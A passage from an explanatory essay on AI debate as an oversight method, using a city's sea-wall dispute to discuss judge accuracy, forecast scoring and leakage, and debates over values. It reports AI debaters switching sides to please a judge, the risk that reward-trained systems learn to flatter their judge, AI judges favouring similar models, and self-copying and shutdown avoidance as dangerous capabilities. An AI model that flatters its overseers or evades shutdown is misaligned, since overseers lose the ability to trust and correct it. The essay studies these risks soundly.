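Discussion among the judges did little to improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the debate in small groups went from 63.0% to 62.2% accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Panels of seven copies of Claude did not improve either. Panels drawn from five different models with varied personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when AI judges debated among themselves, their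 biases grew after the first round.

These tests are also easier than what a jury would face in training, because the debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned and had no chance to learn which mistakes the jurors shared.

In another remedy from the UK AISI post, Alice argues for a claim and Bob can overrule the judge on a limited share of questions. Bob commits to a rule that marks these questions, and the protocol samples from *μ* to check that it marks at most a fraction *ε*. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice would win only when her argument could survive errors on any such set of questions.

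A commenter on the post objected that this may be far too strict, because questions about one harbour are a tiny fraction of everything the council could be asked. If Bob chooses his rule after he hears the topic, he can mark every question that matters to the sea wall, and Alice can never win. The post also raises the problem that *μ* could mean either the questions people normally face or the ones that trained debaters lead them to. A judge who is reliable on normal questions may be very unreliable on the ones debaters lead them to.

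Another commenter asked how anyone could measure *ε* on questions without ground truth. One suggestion was to compare the judge's answers with those of a larger, more expert team that had more time. Another was to raise *ε* until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The first method would miss any error the experts also make, and the second does not measure the judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether judges show known biases, but concede that there may be others nobody has noticed.

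All of this assumes that there is a right answer for the judge to get wrong. The UK AISI agenda explicitly assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even when no one can see it at the time. That holds for the harbour's currents. But if the council favours present taxpayers over future residents, someone would have to establish the right balance between them before calling that a bias.

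## Debates about forecasts and distant consequences

In 2035, the council will be able to check a tide gauge to see whether the sea has risen by more than 4 centimetres since 2025. The flood damage in 2100 will be known too late to help with any decision about the wall.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the debate has brought the two sides closer together. Alice now puts the chance of a rise of more than 4 centimetres at 70%, and Bob puts it at 60%. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues applied to their judges' confidence:

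$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for question *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the sea rises by more than 4 centimetres, Alice scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Bob scores 0.16. If it doesn't, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.36.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Like the rule that Barnes and Christiano use for debates, it rewards honest probabilities. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.22 by saying 60% or 80%, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

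Experimenters can score either the debaters' probabilities or the judge's. Neither score measures who argued better, because a debater can give bad reasons for an accurate probability.

### Why one outcome says so little

Suppose the true chance is 70%, so Alice is exactly right and Bob is 10 points too low:

| | Rise above 4 cm (70% chance) | No such rise (30% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
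| Alice says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Bob says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Alice's advantage | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

Bob gets the better score 30% of the time, although his forecast is worse. Alice's expected advantage is only 0.01, while the standard deviation of her advantage on a single question is about nine times as large:

$$0.20 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.092$$

Averaging over *N* independent questions divides this spread by √*N*. For Alice's expected advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, we need

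$$0.01 = \frac{2 \times 0.092}{\sqrt{N}}, \quad \text{so } N \approx 336$$

If the council held one such debate a month, reaching 336 questions would take 28 years. Even then, Alice would pass the threshold only about half the time, and she would need roughly twice as many questions to pass it 80% of the time. Larger differences between forecasts take far fewer questions to detect. The number needed would be 84 if Bob had said 50% and 1,344 if he had said 65%.

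The same calculation applies to testing whether debate helps. If debates move the council's forecast from 60% to the correct 70%, it takes about 336 debates to show that they helped.

The questions also have to be independent. The council could ask about 336 harbours instead of one, but the same ocean affects them all. If the outcomes at any two harbours had a correlation of 0.2, the 336 questions would give only about as much information as five independent ones, and adding more harbours would barely help.

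Real comparisons have the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test of an AI forecaster on 64 live prediction markets. The researchers who ran the test acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the forecaster from the market consensus.

### AI models that discuss forecasts

No published experiment appears to have had AI debaters argue opposite sides of a forecast before a judge. The closest studies have AI models discuss a question cooperatively, with no assigned sides and no judge, and then combine their forecasts.

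*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 already resolved yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Three AI models first made separate forecasts. Each then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and could revise its own. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one model. The models in a group saw either the same background information or different pieces of it.

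Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy with log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

| Models | Background information | Log loss before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 0.501 → 0.481 |
| Different | Different | 0.475 → 0.453 |
| Copies | Same | 0.525 → 0.545 |
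| Copies | Different | 0.517 → 0.525 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for running four tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models benefit from pooling what they know, because the background information did not significantly improve their forecasts even before the discussion. Copies of one model gained nothing, perhaps because they tend to make the same mistakes. That could matter for AI debate, which often uses two copies of the same model.

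Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, improved the forecasts made by copies of one model by giving the copies different evidence. Their system, InfoDelphi, starts with up to 20 documents per question. It gives the most relevant half to all three copies and divides the rest among them. In two rounds, the copies exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not their probabilities. InfoDelphi then averages the forecasts and pulls the average towards 30%, because AI models tend to be overconfident that events will happen.

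The Brier score was 0.158 on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 0.201 on 231 questions from the FutureX collection. These scores were 13.2% and 17.6% better than those of the best of nine other methods. That method was called Standard Debate, although its models also worked together and all had the same evidence.

Part of the improvement comes from the final adjustment, which Standard Debate did not have. With the same adjustment, Standard Debate scores 0.165 on the Polymarket questions, and InfoDelphi's advantage shrinks to about 5%. The nine other methods were also weak. All of them did worse than a simple rule that gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. That rule would have scored 0.178 and 0.229 on the two question sets. A real forecaster wouldn't know that share in advance, but InfoDelphi beats the rule by about 12%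 on both sets.

When Li and colleagues gave every copy of the model all the evidence and let the copies see each other's probabilities, the Brier score before the final adjustment worsened from 0.165 to 0.182 on the Polymarket questions. After one round of discussion, the copies' disagreement fell by about three-quarters and their errors became almost identical. Hiding the probabilities alone brought the score back to 0.165, even though all the copies still had the same evidence. On the FutureX questions, separate evidence gave a clearly better score than shared evidence even with the probabilities hidden (0.221 against 0.243).

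Models were also less useful in a larger study when they first saw someone else's forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined AI forecasts with existing forecasts from markets, groups of people and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best AI model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. A less accurate forecaster can help if its forecasts tend to differ from the other's in the direction of the actual outcome. When the models saw the existing forecast before making their own, the potential benefit of combining them fell by about half.

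These results suggest that the judge in an AI debate should record its own forecast before seeing either debater's probability. Giving Alice and Bob different documents might also help, but it would be riskier than in a cooperative discussion. If Alice is trying to win, she has a reason to withhold an unfavourable document, and Bob cannot raise a document he has not seen.

### How well AI systems forecast

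By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve soon. The main comparison is ForecastBench, in which people and AI systems forecast future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Half its questions come from regularly updated data, such as prices and counts of riots, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its human experts are superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

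*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from markets.

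The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, since superforecasting is its business, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

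*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, from Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

Some of the AI systems' success on market questions may come from following the market. ForecastBench gives some systems the current market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that clearly beat the price it was given. A test of debate on such questions should therefore also compare the judge's accuracy with the market price's. Otherwise, debate might appear to work simply because both debaters quoted the price.

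AI systems' skill at forecasting makes it more plausible that debate could help an ordinary judge. In the puzzle and programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers. In forecasting, researchers can measure that difference without a panel of experts by comparing the critic and the judge on questions that have since resolved. By October 2025, many AI models ranked above the typical member of the public on ForecastBench.

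But the council's decision depends on two conditional forecasts, one of flood damage with a wall and one of flood damage without it, and only one of them can ever be checked against what happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less conventional questions, starting with conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

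### Testing on past questions

Waiting for forecasts to resolve is slow, so researchers often test AI systems on questions whose outcomes they already know. They ask the system to forecast as if it were still some earlier date, which is called backtesting. A council could test its debate protocol this way by having Alice and Bob argue in 2026 about how far the sea would rise from 2005 to 2015.

However, a debater may recall from its training data how far the sea rose, and then the debate is no longer about a forecast. One debater is defending the correct answer and may have learned in training that it is correct, much as in the experiments with hidden stories. If the judge recalls the outcome, its verdict can be right without help from the debate. In both cases, the test would make debate look better at forecasting than it is.

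Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several less obvious ways for the answer to leak:

- **The choice of questions.** Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a test held in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection, and at least 10% in another, gave themselves away in a similar manner.
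- **Questions written afterwards.** Some researchers turn news articles into forecasting questions. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would think of asking this unless it had happened or the writer had altered a true story.
- **Search engines.** A search limited to dates before October 2024 returned a page announcing that month's Nobel Peace Prize. Even when every page is genuinely old, today's search engine may favour pages that later events made important. A search for "wuhan" limited to 2018 and earlier prominently returned its Institute of Virology.
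- **Training cutoffs.** Developers report a date after which a model should know nothing new, but the date is not a guarantee. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a meeting in November 2023 when a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. It might have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit beforehand.

A common test for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, researchers suspect that it remembers them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can be misleading. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 Brier points,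 because their general knowledge was more up to date for events closer to the cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie also show that a small leak can greatly improve a score. Their model treats a leak as something that pulls an honest forecast part of the way towards the actual outcome. If *w* is the fraction of the way, the leak removes the following share of the honest Brier score:

$$w(2-w)$$

For example, suppose an honest forecaster gives a 60% chance to something that then happens, and scores 0.16. If a leak from a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score improves to 0.04, which removes three-quarters of the error. The improvement is largest on questions with surprising outcomes, where honest forecasters do badly and a good debate would help most.

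Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data alone can separate leaks from real forecasting skill, so researchers need some outside comparison. They can look for a sudden change exactly at the training cutoff, because memories of outcomes stop there while general knowledge should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the events. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage at the cutoff in one case, but no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual comparison.

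The studies of cooperative forecasting also used resolved questions. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's knowledge cutoff to be at least 31 days before the forecast date, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out leaks. The safest test is to record debates about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This is practical for questions that resolve in a few months but barely practical for distant ones, such as the sea level in 2035.

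### When the outcome is decades away

A forecaster who started now would not find out during a normal career whether a forecast for 2100 was right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that forecasters who succeed on short-range questions may learn the wrong habits for long-range ones. For example, expecting things to change more slowly than people think works well for forecasts about next month, but could work badly for forecasts about the next fifty years.

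One substitute is an early indicator, an event that happens sooner and is supposed to help predict the distant outcome. For example, sea level rise by 2035 could be an indicator for flooding in 2100. Other substitutes need no real outcome. They include checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent, scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another, and testing them in simulated worlds.

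Early indicators are useful only if people roughly agree on what they indicate, and a study of a dispute about AI suggests that such agreement can be hard to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week discussion in April and May 2023 among 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

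The institute chose 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had referred them. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

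Their views hardly converged:

| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said their changes of mind had nothing to do with the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem.

Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, because they wanted real demonstrations instead of theoretical arguments, while a negative answer would reassure the concerned group. The institute expected one of the best questions to close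 only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair.

Most of the questions that mattered to the concerned participants did not matter much to the sceptics, and vice versa. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often discussed, seemed unlikely to change many minds.

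The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The concerned group's median forecast for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, was 40%, compared with 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. These views rested on different starting points, as sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

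Unlike an AI debate, the study had no judge, and its participants were trying to understand their disagreement rather than win. The institute had also selected people who disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. A neutral judge might have learned a great deal from the same discussion. Still, the study is some evidence that capable debaters will not settle a dispute about the distant future just by arguing longer.

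Todd (2026) has since provided some early evidence in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. These were different forecasts from those in the 2023 study. Someone who is concerned could argue that the superforecasters' low estimates for 2100 are now less credible. A sceptic could reply that fast progress does not make a catastrophe likely, and that many capability milestones were already poor indicators. The institute had left open how much accuracy about 2030 should affect trust in a forecast for 2100.

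### What the sea in 2035 would reveal about 2100

The sea-wall dispute could have the same problem. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that a flood will overwhelm the city by 2100 if it never builds the wall, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They also say how their forecasts would change once they know whether the sea rose by more than 4 centimetres by 2035:

| | Alice | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
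| Today | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| If the sea rises by more than 4 cm | 66% | 24% | 42 points |
| If it does not | 46% | 14% | 32 points |

These numbers are consistent with their forecasts for 2035. For example, Alice gives the larger rise a 70% chance, so her forecast is 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 46% = 60%. The new measurement would move both forecasts, mostly in the same direction. The gap between them would shrink on average from 40 points to 39 by Alice's probabilities, and to 38 by Bob's. In the most likely case, it would grow slightly.

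A council that rewarded whoever was right about 2035 would therefore learn little about whom to trust on 2100. Bob could accept that the sea was rising quickly and still argue that existing defences were high enough. If Alice lost the 2035 question, she could still argue that most of the rise would come after 2050.

The 4-centimetre threshold may be a poor indicator in any case. Suppose the sea starts rising at the recent global rate of 4.75 millimetres a year. On one path it keeps that rate until 2100, and on the other it speeds up steadily until it has risen by a metre:

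| | Rise by 2035 | Rise by 2040 | Rise by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4.8 cm | 7.1 cm | 36 cm |
| Steady acceleration | 5.9 cm | 9.7 cm | 100 cm |
| Difference | 1.1 cm | 2.6 cm | 64 cm |

Both paths pass 4 centimetres by 2035, so Alice would win that question either way. A threshold between 4.8 and 5.9 centimetres would be more useful in principle, but ordinary yearly variation at one harbour could easily hide a difference of 1.1 centimetres.

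This also weakens Bob's argument for waiting until 2040 to learn from the 2035 measurement. The measurement would be accurate and the council would have it in time, but it might not distinguish a modest rise from a disastrous one. Bob could improve his case by naming evidence that would distinguish them, such as a change in the ice sheets. The debaters would then have to argue about how strongly that change predicts sea level in 2100, which nobody could check directly by 2040 either.

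The debaters can still make early evidence more useful by stating in advance how each result would change their forecasts. If Alice says now that a rise of less than 4 centimetres would lower her forecast to 46%, the council can check in 2035 whether she revised it as promised, though not whether 46% was the right answer.

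## Debates about values

A council could forecast flood damage perfectly and still not know how much today's taxpayers owe to future residents. Whether AI debate can help it decide depends partly on what would make the judge's verdict correct. Some people think there are moral facts that the council could get right or wrong. Others think the right answer is whatever the judge would accept after full reflection. Still others think that people who disagree about values can only look for a fair way to decide.

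### If there are moral facts

If there are moral facts, the council can be wrong about what it owes to future residents, just as it can be wrong about the harbour's currents. The main argument for moral facts is that people treat moral questions as having answers that don't depend on opinion. Most people now think that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone accepted it. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on AI and justice, points out that a discriminatory policy does not become just by being popular. The essay *The despair of normative realism bot* describes one version of this view, in which moral facts exist over and above anything in the natural world.

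Debate would then have the same purpose as it does on factual questions, but the final step would be harder to trust. However far Alice and Bob narrow their dispute, the council must still rule on a moral claim, and neither a tide gauge nor a survey can show whether it ruled correctly. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) relies on David Hume's argument that facts about how people behave do not tell us how they should behave.

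Debate might lead towards the moral facts if people's moral judgments are usually right and their mistakes differ. But if most people today share a moral mistake, the judges will probably share it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves open whether an objective moral good exists, and sets it aside because researchers cannot yet train AI systems to aim at it.

### If the right answer is what the judge would accept after reflection

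That essay aims at human values instead. It defines them roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", and allows for differences between groups. For a councillor, for example, the right answer is the one she would give if someone pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, gave her all the knowledge in the world, and let her think for as long as she liked.

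Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people work towards it by adjusting their principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, or the other way round. For example, a councillor may believe that everyone's losses count equally and also that the city should spend little on people in 2100. Once she notices the conflict, she has to change one of these beliefs.

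On this view, a verdict is wrong if the judge would withdraw it after enough further thought. People can therefore be mistaken about values even if there are no moral facts independent of them. The view also suits debate, which already provides a little of the imagined reflection. Alice can mention a consideration that the council had missed, and Bob can point out a bias in its thinking.

Debate can also lead a judge away from reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to change may reach unbiased verdicts once a debater exposes the bias, but a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it and may end up more biased than before. The essay suggests that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and says experiments are needed to find out whether people are above it.

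There may also be no single end point. A councillor might end up favouring taxpayers if she heard Bob's arguments first, and future residents if she heard Alice's first. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about the view that people should value what an idealized version of them would value, calls this problem indeterminacy. It also raises a concern about circularity. Someone has to decide which changes would make the councillor wiser and which would only make her different, and that decision already involves values.

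### If there are only fair procedures

Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that people have many values with no common measure. If Berlin is right, there may be no correct way to weigh a taxpayer's money against a future resident's safety. The city still has to decide, and people often accept a decision they dislike if they think they had a fair hearing. *Justice After Identity* treats people's preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, and argues that some procedure must still evaluate those preferences and settle conflicts between them.

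People could then judge whether the council reached its verdict fairly, but not whether the verdict was right or wrong. They could check whether both debaters had equal time, and whether the verdict would have changed if the other side had spoken first. They could also ask who gave the council the authority to decide. That question is hard to answer for the sea wall, because the residents of 2100 cannot vote or choose a representative.

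Even when everyone's vote counts equally, the outcome can depend on how the council organises the debates. Suppose it has a third option, moving people inland, and its members divide into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Build now | Wait | Move people |
| B | Wait | Move people | Build now |
| C | Move people | Build now | Wait |

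Two-thirds of the council prefer building to waiting, two-thirds prefer waiting to moving people, and two-thirds prefer moving people to building. Each debate compares two options, so the council needs two debates to choose among three. If nobody changes their mind, the option left out of the first debate always wins the second, so whoever sets the order decides what the city does.

The council might vote to wait, and a year later most members might regret it without having learned any new facts. The three views also differ about what this regret would mean. If there are moral facts, the council was wrong either then or now, but the regret doesn't show which. If the standard is reflection, the regret is evidence against the verdict, as long as it comes from further thought and not a change of mood. If only the procedure matters, the verdict stands until the council votes again.

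### An experiment on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on questions without ground truth. They started with 300 questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as one in which a scientist realises that the military will probably use her work for mass destruction and has to decide whether to continue. Fifty were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

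The researchers first measured the views of four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its view. They then reworded each question and dropped it if any model's answer changed, which left 145 questions.

This filter makes the measured views more trustworthy, but it probably also removed many of the hardest questions. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether to make fun of a stranger who can't reach a high shelf. Of the original 300 questions, 200 came from a collection introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In about half of that collection's scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as braking for a pedestrian.

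The four models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In some debates they spoke in turn, and in others they wrote their arguments for each round at the same time. Each model argued both sides of every question.

In debates where the models spoke in turn, the first speaker chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge, written to conflict with the speaker's own view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description.

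Carro and colleagues call the switching sycophantic, although the models were told to pick a side with the aim of convincing the judge. The switching still suggests a problem for training. A system rewarded for winning may learn to open with the answer its judge already prefers, and on a value question there would be no evidence against that answer that anyone could check.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it usually rated those against as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that this explanation applies to AI systems. The two results may instead differ because different models did the judging. GPT-5 rated individual arguments,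 while Claude 3.5 Haiku decided who won the debates.

The judge usually chose the same side of a question no matter which models were debating it:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more successful side | Share if the judge tossed a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

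The shares for coin tosses are above 50% because one side usually wins more often by luck. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but one side may also have had better arguments, since it is hard to make a good case for taking a bribe. The researchers didn't measure the judge's own views, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. For this reason, they measured every judge's beliefs before the debate in their later study of little-known technologies.

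### Whether honesty explains the wins

Carro and colleagues think their results support the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They point out that earlier experiments treated any debater with the wrong answer as a liar, even if it believed that answer. A debater that is sincerely mistaken may argue just as well as an honest opponent that is right. Carro's team measured the models' views first, so it could compare sincere and insincere arguments directly.

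But a debater can argue against its own view without saying anything false. A lawyer who privately thinks the city should wait to build could still make a strong case for building now, using accurate costs and real concerns about future residents, and her opponent would have no lie to refute. If insincere debaters lose such debates, it must be for some other reason, such as leaving out their best arguments.

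The judge may also have shared the debaters' real views. Suppose a judge ignores the debate and always rules according to its own opinion, and a debater shares that opinion on 80% of questions. The debater will win 80% of the time when it argues for its own view and 20% of the time when it argues against it, so it will look much more persuasive when sincere.

There is good evidence that AI models often share moral views, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways. Scherrer and colleagues found especially strong agreement among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even on scenarios where neither action was clearly better. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 everyday problems and recorded which of ten values, such as security or tradition, their chosen actions served. The correlation between any two models'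 overall priorities was at least 0.99, while the correlation between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

These correlations somewhat overstate the contrast. They compare how often each model favoured each value, so two models could match almost exactly on this measure and still disagree about many problems. Each person also answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000, so chance accounts for more of the variation among people than among models.

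Models disagree about some contested cases. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Pairs of models independently chose among five verdicts and agreed on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. Carro and colleagues kept only questions on which every model's view was stable, so their debaters and judge probably agreed more often.

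In studies of factual questions, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accepted wrong answers when they made the same mistake themselves. Moral questions have no answer key that would reveal a mistake shared by the judge and both debaters.

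An experiment could separate the effect of sincerity from that of shared views by measuring the judge's opinion first and including many questions on which the judge and the debater disagree. The two explanations predict different win rates. In this made-up example, sincerity is worth 10 percentage points either way:

| The debater's own view of its side | The judge's view of that side beforehand | Win rate if only the judge's view matters | Win rate if only sincerity matters |
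|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 100% | 60% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 100% | 40% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 0% | 60% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 0% | 40% |

Real results would probably fall somewhere in between. The most informative case is a sincere debater facing a judge who disagrees, because the two explanations predict different winners.

People would make better judges for this experiment than copies of a model with different instructions, because Huang and colleagues found that models were less reliable at choosing the action that fits a value when they had to play someone who holds it. The experiment should also have models with opposite views defend the same side of a question. Otherwise, debaters who argue for what they believe might win only because the models tend to believe whichever side is easier to defend.

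If sincerity did help debaters win, a verdict would be evidence of what they really think. That would be useful if AI systems were hiding their moral views, but it would not show that those views are right.

### When the order of speaking changes the verdict

When the models in the experiment by Carro and colleagues spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. In five of the six model pairings, it won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. The second speaker can reply to the first within the same round and has the last word.

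But the advantage may partly come from how the models chose sides. The first speaker often picked a side to please the judge described to it. The real judge never received that description and was told to be objective. When the first speaker abandoned its own view, its opponent got to defend that view, and the real judge may well have agreed with it. To measure the effect of order alone, researchers would have to assign sides at random.

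Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that speaking order had large effects in debates without a judge. Their models discussed each dilemma for up to four rounds and tried to reach the correct verdict. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3.1% of dilemmas and Claude on 28.2%. When they answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to follow Claude. Nearly 90% of discussions ended in immediate agreement if Claude went first, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. Someone who tested only one of these formats could easily misjudge how readily GPT-4.1 adopts another model's verdict.

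Discussion can also shift different models' moral judgments in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several others. All six found the harm more acceptable after discussing the dilemma in groups of two or three than when they reasoned alone. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether the discussion improved their judgment.

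### Why truthful answers may not be enough

Some people hope that debate could solve the problem of values indirectly. If debate trained an AI system to tell the truth, people could ask it what they ought to do and follow its answer. Michael (2024) rejects this argument in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael thinks it moves from a defensible claim about truthfulness to a much stronger one about values, and that nobody has a way to supervise answers about values. Buhl and colleagues leave value questions out of their safety case for debate.

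Michael describes two gaps that truthful answers leave open. The specification gap is the difference between what people say and what they want. Suppose the council asks an AI system for the cheapest wall that will keep out the sea for a century. The system proposes one that closes the harbour to fishing boats, and a debate correctly confirms that no cheaper design would work. The design meets the request, but the council also wanted to keep the boats and had not thought to say so.

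Michael sees several problems with the obvious remedy of having a system's users judge the debates themselves. Debaters need to understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and people's values differ, so no single debater would suit everyone. Training at scale also requires an AI model that stands in for the human judge. One such model might work for factual questions, because people can largely agree on what counts as good evidence, but for values it would have to represent many different people, including some unlike anyone in its training data.

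The idealization gap is the difference between what people want and what they would want on reflection. The council may insist on keeping the fishing boats, then realise that its real concern is the fishing families' livelihoods, which it could protect in other ways. Michael thinks this gap is the harder one to close, because there is no ideal version of the council to give the right feedback.

### Specification sandwiching

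To study both gaps, Michael proposes a kind of experiment he calls specification sandwiching. In ordinary sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system, and experts then assess the result. Here, the same person's later judgment takes the place of the experts:

1. A person who knows only their immediate preferences writes down what they want an AI system to do.
2. Another AI system helps them think about what they really want and how to express it.
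3. They revise their instructions.
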